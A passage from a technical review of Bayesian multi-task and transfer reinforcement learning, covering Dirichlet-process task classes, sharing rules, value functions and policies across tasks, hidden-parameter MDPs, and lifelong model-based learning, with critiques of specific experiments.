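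The 2007 method has some accidental protection against creating too many classes, because it keeps the most probable sample instead of averaging over all of them. In the example with ten tasks, the single class is nine times as probable as any one grouping with an odd task out, though less probable than all those groupings combined. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition* (2016) finds that in the most probable grouping of a Gaussian mixture, the number of clusters within any fixed region stays bounded as the data grow. That number may still be wrong, and the sampler may never visit the most probable grouping, but the method seems unlikely to keep adding new classes for the same kind of maze.

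A more principled remedy is to let the agent learn $\alpha$ as well. This adds little computation because, as Neal points out, the update for $\alpha$ depends only on the current number of classes. Miller and Harrison conjectured that the inconsistency could remain even then. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases it doesn't. With a suitable prior on $\alpha$, the posterior settles on the true number of classes, while with any fixed $\alpha$ it fails to do so on the same data. Their general theorem requires each class's distribution to have a bounded range that doesn't overlap with any other class's. As the count settles, the estimate of $\alpha$ falls toward zero, so the agent expects new kinds of environment less and less. That is right if the source has only a few kinds, and even with an $\alpha$ of 0.01,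 evidence as strong as in maze 2 would give a new class a probability of 92%.

One could also replace the Dirichlet process with a finite number of classes and a prior on that number. Miller and Harrison recommend this when the number itself is of interest. The inferred number converges to the true one as tasks accumulate, provided the model assumes the right shape of distribution within each class. If the costs within a class are skewed and the model assumes Gaussians, it will use more and more Gaussians to fit the skew. Each added Gaussian improves the agent's predictions, but the classes no longer correspond to kinds of maze.

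## Can values, policies and rules be carried over in the same way?

So far, the classes have described the rewards of environments and, in principle, their transitions. But $\theta_k$ can be anything an agent learns about a task, such as a set of rules for what actions do, a value function (the expected future reward from each state) or a policy. An agent that carries over a policy has almost nothing to compute in a new task, while one that carries over a model still has to do all the planning. But a policy mixes facts about rewards and transitions, which may change separately from one task to the next.

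### Rules for what actions do

To share what it knows about transitions, an agent needs a compact description of them. *Learning Probabilistic Relational Dynamics for Multiple Tasks* (Deshpande, Milch and colleagues, 2007) uses rules about kinds of object. One rule covers a robot that tries to lift block X off block Y when nothing is on X and the gripper is empty and dry. With probability 0.7 the robot ends up holding X, and with probability 0.2 X falls onto the table. The remaining 0.1 covers no change and rare effects that the rule doesn't describe. Under another rule, the chance of success is only 0.2 when the gripper is wet. X and Y stand for any blocks, so both rules work for any number of blocks on the table.

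The agent can't describe a class of rule sets by an average and a spread, because a rule set isn't a list of numbers. Deshpande and colleagues' prior instead consists of a prototype rule set and a random process that edits it. For each task, the process copies most of the prototype's rules, drops or adds some conditions, and occasionally creates a new rule. It then draws the outcome probabilities from the prototype's Dirichlet distribution. The more edits a rule set needs, the less probable it is under the prior. The program learns by alternating between searching for the best rules in each task given the prototype and searching for the best prototype given the rules. When it moves to a new task, it can discard the old data and keep only the prototype.

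In one experiment, each simulated robot had a gripper that could lift only one of seven sizes of block, and the size varied from task to task. The blocks' colours and textures made no difference. From the earlier tasks, the program learned a prototype with a single rule whose conditions included a particular size. That size was usually wrong for the next robot, but the prototype still carried over the over-hypothesis that size determines which blocks a robot can lift. The program only had to replace the size, and it consistently needed fewer examples than a program without the prototype.

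The experiment tested only predictions. The program learned from independently sampled state transitions, and the robot never chose an action or received a reward. Deshpande and colleagues found that with small training sets the prior on conditions and outcomes overwhelmed the data, so they weakened it by taking the square root of its probabilities. They take this as a sign that the prior spreads its probability too evenly over possible formulas. A prior over symbols is evidently harder to get right than one over penalties for coloured squares.

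### Value functions

An agent that knows the rules perfectly still has to plan. Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh (2010), in *Bayesian Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, put the prior on value functions instead, partly because very different MDPs can have similar ones. For example, two mazes might be identical except that the left and right buttons are swapped. Their transitions and best policies differ, but each square has the same value under the best policy because it is the same distance from the goal. An agent that carries over the values only has to press each button once to find out which one leads to the better square.

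The agent can't observe values directly, but each reward is evidence about two of them. If $V(x)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $x$ under the agent's current policy, and the agent moves from $x$ to $x'$ and receives $r$, then

$$r = V(x) - \gamma V(x') + \text{noise}.$$

Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh model $V$ as a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of states are jointly Gaussian. In the version they work out, $V(x) = \sum_j w_j \phi_j(x)$, where the features $\phi_j$ are fixed and only the weights $w_j$ vary between tasks. The problem is again to estimate Gaussian numbers, so the formulas for the red squares apply, with vectors in place of single numbers.

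If all tasks belong to one class, their weights come from a common Gaussian prior. The algorithm starts with a guess at this prior, computes a posterior for the weights in each task, re-estimates the prior from those posteriors, and repeats until nothing changes. For a single weight with posterior mean $m_k$ and variance $v_k$ in task $k$, the re-estimated prior is (apart from small terms that come from the prior one level up)

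$$\text{mean} = \text{average of } m_k, \qquad \text{variance} = \text{average of } \big[(m_k - \text{mean})^2 + v_k\big].$$

The class priors in Wilson and colleagues' 2007 method were too narrow, and the term $v_k$ corrects this. In the earlier example, the variance of the estimates between mazes was only 0.5, and adding their posterior variance of 0.5 gives the correct variance of 1.

If the number of classes is unknown, Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh use a Dirichlet process and alternate between estimating each class's prior as above and redrawing the class labels. They chose distributions for which the probability of a new class has an exact formula, so they don't need auxiliary classes. (The step that redraws the labels does treat the estimated weights as exact, so some of the old flaw remains.)

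The method can be used for joint learning or for transfer. In joint learning, the agent has a few samples from each of many tasks and uses them to improve all its estimates at once. In transfer, it keeps the old tasks' labels and weights fixed and assigns only the new task to a class. If the new task joins an existing class, the tasks in that class supply its prior. If it starts a new class, the agent learns it exactly as it would without the old tasks.

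Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh first tested the inference without reinforcement learning, on polynomials with six weights drawn from four classes. They measured how much sharing reduced the squared error compared with fitting each polynomial separately. The table shows the smallest and largest reductions as the numbers of tasks and samples per task each varied from 20 to 100.

| Source of the tasks | Method | Reduction in error |
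|---|---|---|
| One of the four classes | One shared prior | 30% to 68% |
| All four classes | One shared prior | 30% to 54% |
| All four classes | Unknown number of classes | 46% to 78% |

With tasks from all four classes, a single prior still helped, but it had to be wide enough to cover every class. At best it left 46% of the error, about twice as much as the method that inferred the classes did. That method did nearly as well as one given the correct classes in advance, and the difference between them was significant only with 20 samples per task, where it was at most about 5%. For tasks from a single class, the gain was largest with many tasks and few samples in each, and smallest with few tasks and many samples.

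The more relevant test was balancing a pole on a moving cart. The tasks came from two classes, one with light, short poles and one with heavy, long poles. An agent that learned each task separately levelled off after about 1,200 samples per task, when it could keep the pole up for about 2,500 steps. With ten tasks and at most 500 samples in each, both ways of sharing outperformed separate learning, and inferring the classes worked better than a single prior as the samples increased. This is stronger evidence than the polynomials provide, because nothing guaranteed that the value functions would fit the assumed model. But the two kinds of pole were easy to tell apart, and an agent could instead infer the few masses and lengths that differed, as hidden-parameter models do.

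Sharing values is more complicated than sharing models because a value function depends on the policy as well as the environment, and the agent changes its policy as it learns. The mass of a pole stays the same whatever the agent does, but two poles may have similar values under a poor policy and quite different ones under a good policy, or the reverse. Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh's agent therefore has to infer the classes again each time it improves its policies.

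### Policies

In many environments the agent can't see the state. A robot in a corridor may observe a wall on its left and an opening ahead, which could be true of a dozen places. To act well, the robot can track the probability of being in each place, but this requires a model, and planning with these probabilities takes far more computation than solving an ordinary MDP. With several tasks, the agent would have to replan every time it regrouped them. In *Multi-task Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Stochastic Environments*, Li, Liao and Carin (2009) avoid the model and share policies across tasks instead.

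Each policy has a few internal states that serve as memory. In internal state $z$, the policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(z,a)$. After the next observation $o$, it moves to internal state $z'$ with probability $W(z,a,o,z')$. The parameters $\theta$ are these probabilities and the probability of starting in each internal state. A Dirichlet process groups environments that can use the same policy.

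Bayesian inference normally needs the probability of the data under each $\theta$, but a policy doesn't predict what an environment will do. Li and colleagues replace that probability with an estimate $\hat V(\theta)$ of the reward the policy would earn:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{episodes}) \;\propto\; \hat V(\theta)\, G_0(\theta).$$

$\hat V$ is computed from episodes recorded under another policy, with more weight given to those in which the policy $\theta$ would probably have taken the same actions. An environment then tends to join a class if that class's policy would have received high reward there.

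This can be used to search for good policies, but the result isn't a posterior in the usual sense. Suppose policies A and B are equally probable beforehand and earn 1 and 3 points per episode. The formula gives B a probability of 75%. If every episode brought 10 extra points whatever the agent did, that probability would fall to 13/24, or 54%, although B would still earn 2 points more than A. Because $\hat V$ is an average, B also stays at 75% after a million episodes, whereas ordinary likelihoods multiply as data accumulate and the probability concentrates on one answer. An agent can still use the most probable policy, but it shouldn't treat these probabilities as a measure of its uncertainty.

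Sharing policies has a practical advantage, since they can need less data than models. Li and colleagues compared their method on a single task with one that learned a model and then planned with it. The task was Hallway2, a standard maze with 92 states and very noisy observations. The model-based method did worse, even though its training data contained at least as many actions suggested by an expert. Li and colleagues explain that a model has to cover the whole environment, while a policy only has to cover what leads to reward.

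The multi-task tests used ten mazes built from three layouts, with between 3 and 240 recorded episodes per maze for each learner. Grouping generally did much better than learning each maze alone or pooling all the data. With very few episodes, it did about as well as pooling, and with many, separate learning caught up. Another test used real sonar measurements in a task where an agent moves around an underwater object and decides whether it is a target or clutter. Two of the four targets were cylindrical and two were irregular. Grouping gave the highest accuracy for every amount of training data, while pooling did worse than separate learning even when data were scarce. Since all the episodes were recorded in advance, none of these tests shows whether a shared policy helps an agent explore. In the maze tests, many of the recorded actions also came from a planner that knew the true model.

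An agent can share policies within a task as well as between tasks. In their 2012 follow-up, Wilson and colleagues argue that transfer helps a reinforcement learning agent both generalise from sparse experience and explore more efficiently. In *Bayesian Policy Search for Multi-Agent Role Discovery*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) developed a prior for tactical battles in Wargus, a strategy game where a program controls several military units at once.

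In the 2010 method, units with the same role share one policy. The program assigns roles with a modified Dirichlet process, which leaves the number of roles open. A unit is more likely to join a role whose members resemble it in features such as speed, range and distance from the enemy, and the program learns which features matter. As in Li and colleagues' method, a policy's estimated reward replaces a likelihood. The program carries over the roles' policies and the rule for assigning units to roles to the next battle, so it can give a role learned with four archers to eight archers on another map.

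Wilson and colleagues first trained the program on 40 episodes of expert play on each of three maps, after which it won every game. It had learned sensible roles, such as archers that protect a ballista (a large siege weapon) while the ballista attacks the enemy base. Priors from two of these maps then greatly sped up learning on two larger maps, where the methods that started from scratch hadn't found the best policy by the end of the experiment.

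The most telling result was that the program, without an expert, could learn the hardest of the transfer maps after working out its own roles on an easier one. When it started from scratch on the hard map, it did no better than the other methods, and random play won none of 500 games there. An agent that almost never wins by accident has hardly anything to learn from, so a prior can determine whether it learns at all. However, each of these priors came from a single earlier map. The program learned what units have in common from the many units in a battle, and we can't tell much from the experiment about how well it would estimate the variation between maps.

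### Same corridors, opposite rewards

Sharing values and policies is most likely to fail when two environments have the same dynamics but opposite rewards. One example is a corridor of five squares with an exit at each end. In one version, the left exit gives a reward of +1 and the right exit gives −1, and in the other version the rewards are reversed. The table gives the value of each square under the best policy, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

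| Square, from left to right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left exit brings +1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Right exit brings +1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

An agent that has met both versions equally often and keeps one prior for values learns roughly the average values in the bottom row. These rise slightly toward both ends, so they lead the agent to the nearer exit, which is wrong half the time. A single policy for both versions can't do better than chance either. A single prior for the model, by contrast, is precise about the moves and uncertain about the exits, which accurately reflects what the agent knows.

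Classes solve this problem once the agent has encountered both versions. If it goes left and receives −1, that reward identifies its class, and it can switch to the stored policy for that class without planning. Here a stored policy is more convenient than a model.

Transfer is harder when the agent has only met the first version. Whether it shares values, policies or a model, it will go left and lose a point, because even the model is wrong about the exits. After that, an agent with shared values or policies has to open a new class and start over. An agent with a shared model can keep its knowledge of the moves, drop its beliefs about the exits, and walk straight to the other end to see what is there. This saves little in a corridor, but in a maze of 225 squares with four moves each and unknown walls, the agent avoids relearning the results of 900 moves.

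Li and colleagues ran an experiment close to this case. They made six versions of Hallway2 that differed only in the location of the goal, three near one corner and three near the opposite one. Pooling did better than separate learning up to 540 episodes per version, and worse beyond that. Grouping never did worse than either, and its lead was largest near 540. With 810 episodes per version, the algorithm had almost stopped sharing between any two versions. The six versions together supplied 4,860 episodes from the same corridors, but each policy drew on little more than its own 810. It was right to keep policies for different goals separate, but the algorithm had no way to share only what it had learned about the corridors.

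There is a way to reuse policies without mixing in the old rewards. Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks with the same transitions, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and only the weights vary. Their agent keeps a collection of policies from earlier tasks. Under this assumption, the value of a fixed policy is

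$$V^\pi = \sum_j w_j F_j^\pi,$$

where $F_j^\pi$ is the discounted amount of feature $j$ that the policy collects. The amounts don't depend on the weights, so an agent that stores them can re-evaluate every old policy as soon as it knows the new weights. In the corridor, going left from the middle collects 0.81 of the feature "left exit". Its value is +0.81 in the first version and −0.81 in the second, and the agent can work this out before it takes a step. If the collection also contains "go right", the agent has its answer. If not, it at least knows that it needs a new policy.

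### Should rewards and transitions have separate classes?

Even when tasks share a model, the agent can lose its knowledge of the corridors if each class contains both rewards and transitions, because unfamiliar rewards can push a task into a new class. The alternative is to give each task two labels, one for its transitions and one for its rewards, with a separate Dirichlet process for each.

Suppose there are three kinds of transitions and four kinds of reward, and all twelve combinations are equally common. After ten tasks, there is a 42% chance that the next task has a combination the agent hasn't seen. An agent with joint classes would have to treat that task as new. The chance that the task's transitions are new is under 2%, and the chance that its rewards are new is about 6%. With separate classes, the agent almost always has a relevant prior for both.

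Separate classes do worse than joint classes when transitions and rewards are correlated across tasks. Suppose five earlier tasks had slippery floors and a goal in the north, and five had dry floors and a goal in the south. In the next task, the agent slips on its first few steps. With joint classes it heads north at once, while with separate classes it still considers north and south equally likely, because what it learns about the floor doesn't change its beliefs about the reward class.

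Franklin and Frank (2018) compared these two kinds of agent in *Compositional clustering in task structure learning*, as part of their work on how people generalise. They found that which agent does better depends on how noisy the observations are and how much the transitions reveal about the rewards. The mutual information between transitions and rewards is zero in the example with twelve combinations and one bit in the example with the floors. They also proposed an agent that learns which of the two strategies to rely on.

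A single prior can also combine both. The agent counts how often each pair has occurred, but starts every pair with a small amount based on how common its two parts are. If these starting amounts add up to the weight of one task, then on a slippery floor north has a weight of 5.25 and south has 0.25, leaving aside goals in new places. The agent goes north first because that is 21 times as probable. If the goal turns out to be in the south, only the combination is new, since the agent already has a prior for slippery floors and another for southern goals.

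## How does the approach handle continuous states and hidden physical differences?

An agent in a maze can count what happened on each square because it keeps returning to the same squares. A robot almost never returns to exactly the same combination of joint angles and speeds, so it needs a model that generalises from each state to others nearby. Physical differences between tasks also tend to be gradual. Poles, for example, can differ in weight by any amount, so an agent that sorts them into classes needs more classes to predict their motion more accurately.

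Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, addressed both problems. A hidden-parameter MDP is a family of MDPs that share their states, actions and rewards, while their transitions depend on a few numbers $\theta_k$ that the agent can't observe:

$$\theta_k \sim P_\Theta, \qquad s' \sim P(s' \mid s, a, \theta_k).$$

One example is an agent that swings bats of different lengths and weights. The hidden numbers stay constant throughout a task, and the agent knows when it gets a new bat. It then only has to estimate those few numbers rather than relearn how bats swing.

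Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's agent infers from earlier tasks how many hidden parameters there are and what each one does, so the parameters it finds needn't match the quantities a physicist would name. Their method doesn't assume that anyone knows the equations of motion or where a quantity such as length enters them.

### Weighted sums of shared functions

The model predicts how much each state variable $d$ (a position or a speed, say) changes when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ of task $k$:

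$$s'_d - s_d = f_{ad}(s) + \sum_j z_{jad}\, w_{kj}\, g_{jad}(s) + \text{noise}.$$

The function $f$ describes the average behaviour, and each $g_j$ describes how hidden parameter $j$ alters it. All tasks share these functions and differ only in their weights $w_{kj}$ for task $k$, which come from a Gaussian prior whose mean the agent estimates from earlier tasks. The switches $z_{jad}$ are 0 or 1 and turn off parameters that don't matter for a given action and variable. Their prior is the Indian buffet process, which doesn't fix the number of hidden parameters in advance, much as a Dirichlet process doesn't fix the number of classes.

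Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh also used weighted sums, but of features that a designer chose in advance. Here the functions have Gaussian-process priors, and the agent learns their shapes from a large batch of data on earlier tasks. It then holds the functions and switches fixed, so only the weights are unknown in a new task.

For a single hidden parameter, let the prior for its weight have mean $m$ and variance $v$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance. If an observed change differs from the average behaviour by $y$, the updated variance $v'$ and mean $m'$ are

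$$\frac{1}{v'} = \frac{1}{v} + \frac{g(s)^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad m' = v'\left(\frac{m}{v} + \frac{g(s)\,y}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $g(s) = 1$, this is the update for the red squares. The factor $g(s)$ makes some states much more informative than others, just as lifting a cup reveals how full it is but seeing it from across the room doesn't. With $v = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, one step in a state where $g(s) = 0.5$ reduces the variance of the weight from 1 to 0.04. One step where $g(s) = 0.02$ reduces it only to 0.96, so the agent would need 625 such steps to learn as much.

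Doshi-Velez and Konidaris first tested the hidden-parameter model's predictions on a pole balanced on a cart. The agent learned the shared functions from seven combinations of pole mass and length, and then received 50 observed transitions from each of 25 combinations. A single Gaussian process fitted to all the earlier data had six times the hidden-parameter model's error in predicting changes in the pole's angular velocity. Adding the 50 new observations to the pooled data hardly helped, because the old data outweighed them. A model that used only the new observations had fifteen times the hidden-parameter model's error.

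The gain appeared only for changes that depend on mass and length. The hidden-parameter model did about as well as the pooled one at predicting changes in the cart's position and the pole's angle, which depend on the current speeds instead. The inferred parameters were also sensible. One rose with both mass and length, another rose with mass alone, and a third seemed to correct for extreme lengths.

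Better predictions don't improve behaviour in this task, because the best policy for every pole is to push the cart toward the side on which the pole is falling. The second task was the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent swings upright by applying torque at the middle joint. A policy learned for one pair of link masses usually does poorly on another. After training on eight pairs, the agent came close to the performance of planning with the true model by its second episode. It reached near-optimal performance by the fifth, while an agent that started from an average model took 15 episodes.

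These results are good evidence that a few weights can capture physical differences, though the test was somewhat easy. All eight training pairs were among the 16 test pairs, so half the test was recognising familiar pendulums. The experiments also started with plentiful data on several tasks, whereas Wilson and colleagues' agent learns one task at a time.

### Hidden parameters as inputs to a network

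In a weighted sum, doubling a weight doubles its effect, but many physical quantities don't work like that. For a fixed force, doubling an object's mass halves its acceleration. A sum can approximate such a curve with extra functions, but in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2017), Killian, Konidaris and colleagues used a more flexible model. They feed the state, the action and the hidden parameters together into a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over each of its internal weights instead of a single value. The hidden parameters can then affect the prediction in any way the network can represent, and their effect can differ between states.

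This also changes how the model represents uncertainty. Killian and colleagues trained it on two versions of a navigation task, using data from a different area in each. Its predictions for the first version were three times as uncertain in the area explored only in the second, so the network didn't treat experience from one version as fully applicable to the other. According to Killian and colleagues, the 2013 method also needed every training task to cover the same combinations of states and actions. An experimenter can meet that requirement with a robot by driving it through the same positions in each task, but can't put patients through identical states of health.

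The 2013 model also predicts each state variable separately, while the network predicts them jointly and can learn that they change together. In a patient with HIV, for example, the amount of virus and the number of infected cells are closely linked.

The third reason was computation time. Over 300 episodes of the navigation task, training took a little more than 8 hours with the network and almost 70 with Gaussian processes. Killian and colleagues had given the Gaussian processes eleven inputs instead of the original two and hadn't used available methods for speeding them up, so the gap would probably be smaller for a well-tuned version.

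The experiments compared the new model with a weighted sum of network outputs, a single average model, a model trained from scratch and a learner without a model. The hidden-parameter methods were trained on 500 episodes from each of two earlier versions of the navigation task, eight acrobots and five simulated HIV patients. On a new acrobot, the new model gave an optimal policy after one episode, and the other model-based methods did so after two. The largest differences appeared in the HIV task. Each simulated patient has 22 hidden physiological parameters, which the model summarises in five numbers, and the agent chooses one of four treatment options every five days. The new model gave an optimal policy after one episode, with the weighted sum second and the average model third. One episode wasn't enough to learn a usable model from scratch.

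An episode in the HIV task lasts 1,000 days, however, and the agent begins it with an untrained policy, so "after one episode" means after almost three years of exploratory treatment. That is harmless in a simulator but would not be in a clinic, where a prior would be valuable mostly for choosing sensible treatments from the first day. With enough episodes, all the methods learned good policies for the acrobot and HIV tasks, so the benefit is faster learning.

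The navigation results are weaker evidence that a weighted sum is too limited, because the task has only two versions and a weighted sum can represent both exactly. It can give each version its own function, with a weight of 1 in that version and 0 in the other. Killian and colleagues attribute the weighted sum's poorer performance to interactions it can't model, but the problem was more likely in fitting the functions to the data. Their explanation is more plausible for the HIV task, which has many continuous parameters.

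### What a single estimate leaves out

To adapt to a new task, Killian and colleagues' agent first adjusts the hidden parameters by gradient descent until the network predicts the observed transitions well, while holding the distribution over the network's weights fixed. It later updates the network too. The objection to the first step is that it is essentially maximum likelihood, so it produces a single value for the hidden parameters with no measure of its uncertainty. The prior supplies a starting point, but the stated objective has no term that penalizes estimates far from the prior.

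For example, a single step in the uninformative state described earlier, where $g(s) = 0.02$, gives a maximum-likelihood estimate with a standard error of 5, although the prior already placed the weight within about 1 of its mean. Bayes' rule would barely change the estimate. Maximum likelihood replaces it with a much worse one, and needs 25 such steps to become as accurate as the prior mean. A short run of gradient descent does less damage because it stops before the estimate has moved far from its starting point.

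Losing uncertainty about the hidden parameters also affects exploration. Dearden and colleagues had noted that point estimates in general omit information that could guide exploration. The Bayesian neural network still represents uncertainty about its weights, which can show that the agent knows little about a region. But two masses may both fit the data so far and call for different actions, and an agent with a single estimated mass has no reason to look for an observation that would distinguish them. Killian and colleagues name exploration to identify the hidden parameters as a possible extension.

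Doshi-Velez and Konidaris keep a full Gaussian belief about the weights but plan with its mean, because optimal planning under uncertainty would take too much computation. Their agent therefore doesn't use its uncertainty to explore. Later methods try to keep this uncertainty and use it. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025), for instance, infers a distribution over the task parameters and cites the resulting measure of uncertainty as an advantage over other forms of meta-learning.

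### One posterior for the family, one for the task

In *Model-based Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Exploration* (2022), Fu, Yu and colleagues returned to learning tasks that arrive one at a time. Killian and colleagues had found this difficult because a flexible network can overfit the first few tasks and then adapt poorly to a different one. Fu and colleagues train a family model on data from all tasks so far and a separate task model on data from the current task only. Both are Bayesian neural networks, and each new task model starts as a copy of the family model.

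Both networks predict the next state and the reward, and in both the unknown $\omega$ is the network's whole set of weights instead of a short list of physical parameters. An exact posterior over so many weights is out of reach, so the agent uses variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Here each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution $q$, and training minimises

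$$D_{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\text{data} \mid \omega)\big].$$

The first term penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior $p$, and the second rewards it for predicting the data. The family model has a fixed Gaussian prior, while the task model's prior comes from the family model. To choose an action, the agent draws networks from the task posterior, simulates several hundred candidate action sequences, and repeatedly refines the best ones.

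Fu and colleagues expect the family posterior to converge to the task distribution as tasks accumulate, and they prove that learning takes less experience when the resulting prior is close to the truth. But their update for the family treats all the data as coming from one set of weights, so the posterior keeps narrowing however much the tasks differ, as it does with pooling. If each of the four mazes in the red-square example had supplied 100 rewards, a pooled posterior would give the next maze a prior worth 400 observations, while the differences between the mazes justify a prior worth only about 12.

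In practice, the algorithm ties the task model only loosely to the prior. Fu and colleagues weight the first term of the objective at only 0.0001. The task model overfitted in the first few episodes, so they used the family model's predictions until more data had come in. The family model probably helps mainly as a good starting point for training, and less as a calibrated estimate of how much tasks vary.

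### Forward and backward transfer

The main experiments used three simulated bodies: a two-legged "cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. In one set of tasks, gravity varied from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal strength. In another, the sizes and masses of body parts varied over the same range. Each set had 40 tasks for the cheetah and 20 for each of the other two bodies.

Fu and colleagues compared their method with a version of Killian and colleagues' model that used Fu's planner and also predicted rewards. They also compared it with the same kind of task model trained from scratch. A third baseline, LPG-FTW, builds each policy from shared components. It received twice as many samples per task because it learns without a model of the environment. The table shows the average reward on the gravity tasks at the start of training on a task, at the end of that training, and after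 the agent had moved on to later tasks.

| Body and stage | Fu and colleagues | Adapted Killian model | LPG-FTW, twice the samples | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, start | 161 | 127 | −82 | −84 |
| Cheetah, end | 227 | 170 | −29 | −40 |
| Cheetah, earlier tasks | 232 | 98 | −30 | |
| Hopper, start | 268 | 230 | 306 | 19 |
| Hopper, end | 333 | 286 | 352 | 20 |
| Hopper, earlier tasks | 361 | 312 | 347 | |
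| Walker, start | 249 | 218 | 141 | 4 |
| Walker, end | 334 | 269 | 166 | 210 |
| Walker, earlier tasks | 364 | 173 | 168 | |

The comparison with learning from scratch gives clear evidence of forward transfer, since both methods use the same kind of network and planner. On the walker, the new method's average score at the start of a task was higher than the average from learning from scratch at the end. The new method's starting scores slightly overstate its initial performance, because Fu and colleagues began recording only after the task model had started to collect data. On the hopper, LPG-FTW started and finished higher with its doubled samples, and its underlying single-task learner was also stronger there.

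A fourth baseline, elastic weight consolidation, keeps one policy network and penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It did well on the hopper but scored below −3,400 at every stage on the cheetah with varying gravity. Fu and colleagues explain that a single policy can't handle such different tasks.

In backward transfer, the agent chooses between the two models during planning. For every prediction on an old task, it draws several networks from the old task model and several from the current family model, then uses the model whose draws agree more closely. The family model has since been trained on more of the state space, so it can fill in regions the agent barely visited during the old task. But if its posterior is too narrow, its draws may agree on a wrong prediction where tasks differ. In a robot-arm task with a hidden goal, choosing between the models in this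 way did better than relying on either one alone.

Across the six sets of tasks, average reward on earlier tasks was 2% to 9% higher than it had been when training on those tasks ended. Most of these gains were no larger than the variation between the three runs, but all six were positive, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. The adapted Killian model got worse at earlier tasks in four of the six sets, including a fall from 170 to 98 on the cheetah with varying gravity. This supports keeping separate task models, since that baseline uses one network for all tasks.

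The contribution of the task model's uncertainty is less clear. In the goal-reaching task, a Bayesian task model adapted faster than an ordinary network. In the hopper and walker tasks, Fu and colleagues found that an ordinary network worked fine for the task model, as long as the family model was Bayesian.

Fu and colleagues also tried sequences of 10 and 50 different kinds of robot-arm task, such as pushing an object or closing a drawer. These tasks differ in more than a few hidden numbers. The method was about level with LPG-FTW on the 10 tasks and clearly ahead on the 50, which they attribute to a more accurate family model. That is plausible, but the two sequences differed in which tasks they contained as well as in how many.

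### Did the 2007 method only infer a label?

Fu and colleagues criticise Wilson and colleagues' 2007 method because it works only in discrete settings. They are wrong to say that it "only infers the category label of a new MDP", since the agent samples a maze's actual penalties as well as its class.

The second criticism applies to the 2007 maze experiments and planner, but not to the hierarchical model. The parameters $\theta_k$ in a class can be continuous, as the penalties were, and Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh used Dirichlet-process classes to balance poles with continuous positions and speeds. The 2007 method lacks a way to learn a model of continuous motion and plan with it.

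The approach can also explicitly infer that a task is of a new kind, an ability that the later methods gave up. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris use a single Gaussian prior for each hidden weight, so their agent has no explicit way to make this inference. If a robot's joint jams, the agent will look for the mass or friction that best explains the jam, but no value may explain it well. A mixture of priors over the hidden parameters could represent both gradual differences within a kind of robot and sharp differences between kinds.

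### Hidden parameters in 2025 and 2026

Hidden-parameter models are still actively used, mostly in robotics, and researchers now often let the parameters affect the rewards too. Methods differ in how they estimate the parameters and how they handle errors.

*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent in simulators where the true values of the hidden parameters are available. A recurrent network learns to estimate them from recent states and actions, and the agent feeds these estimates to both its environment model and its policy. Its average reward over five tasks was 669, compared with 473 for DreamerV2, the method it extends. The advantage was largest when a robot arm had to sort objects by a weight it couldn't observe directly (555 against 168), but a standard model-free method did better at throwing a ball. The approach also needs training environments whose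 hidden parameters can be measured.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) returns to weighted sums, with neural networks as the shared functions. The agent estimates the weights by least squares, which is again maximum likelihood if the noise is Gaussian. It sets a safety margin from the size of its recent prediction errors rather than from a posterior over the weights, and a "shield" blocks actions whose predicted outcome falls within that margin. The agent trained with gravity, friction and other parameters at 0.3 to 1.7 on the experiment's scale. In simulated tests with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, it balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. The margin can make an agent cautious when its model is poor, but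 it doesn't indicate which action would improve the model.

Two papers from 2026 address the missing uncertainty more directly. *Ada-Diffuser* uses amortised inference, in which a trained network outputs a posterior over the hidden variables. *Learning What Matters* trains a policy both to earn reward and to collect data that help estimate the parameters.

The original definition also assumes that the hidden parameters stay constant throughout a task. A robot that drives from firm ground onto ice breaks this assumption without any signal that a new task has begun. Averaging over its whole history would give it a friction estimate that fits neither surface. Murillo-González and Liu (2025), in *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning*, use changepoint detection to find these changes. At each step, the robot assigns a probability to every possible time of the last change, and updates these probabilities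 according to how well the data since then predict the new observation. For example, if changes occur on 1% of steps and an observation is 100 times as probable after a change as without one, the robot puts the probability of a change at about 50%, and a second such observation raises it to 99%.

In Murillo-González and Liu's method, a robot represents each "situation" by the distribution of its recent movements. It labels the situation and uses the label as an extra input to its model of motion. They tested this on a ground vehicle, in simulation and on real terrain, and on a simulated quadrotor in changing wind. The models needed less data and outperformed reinforcement learning baselines and physics-based controllers.

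These labels reintroduce something like the 2007 classes, but the robot can add new ones only during training. In deployment, it picks the closest match from a fixed library, so it treats even a new kind of surface as a familiar one.

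## How should an agent explore once it has a learned prior?

A learned prior gives an agent expectations about a new environment, but it doesn't determine how the agent should act. Two agents with identical beliefs can behave differently if one acts on its best guess and the other tests that guess first. Wilson and colleagues' agent acts according to the most probable of several sampled MDPs, which is only one way to turn a posterior into actions. The ideal way is easy to define but almost never possible to compute.

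### Planning with beliefs

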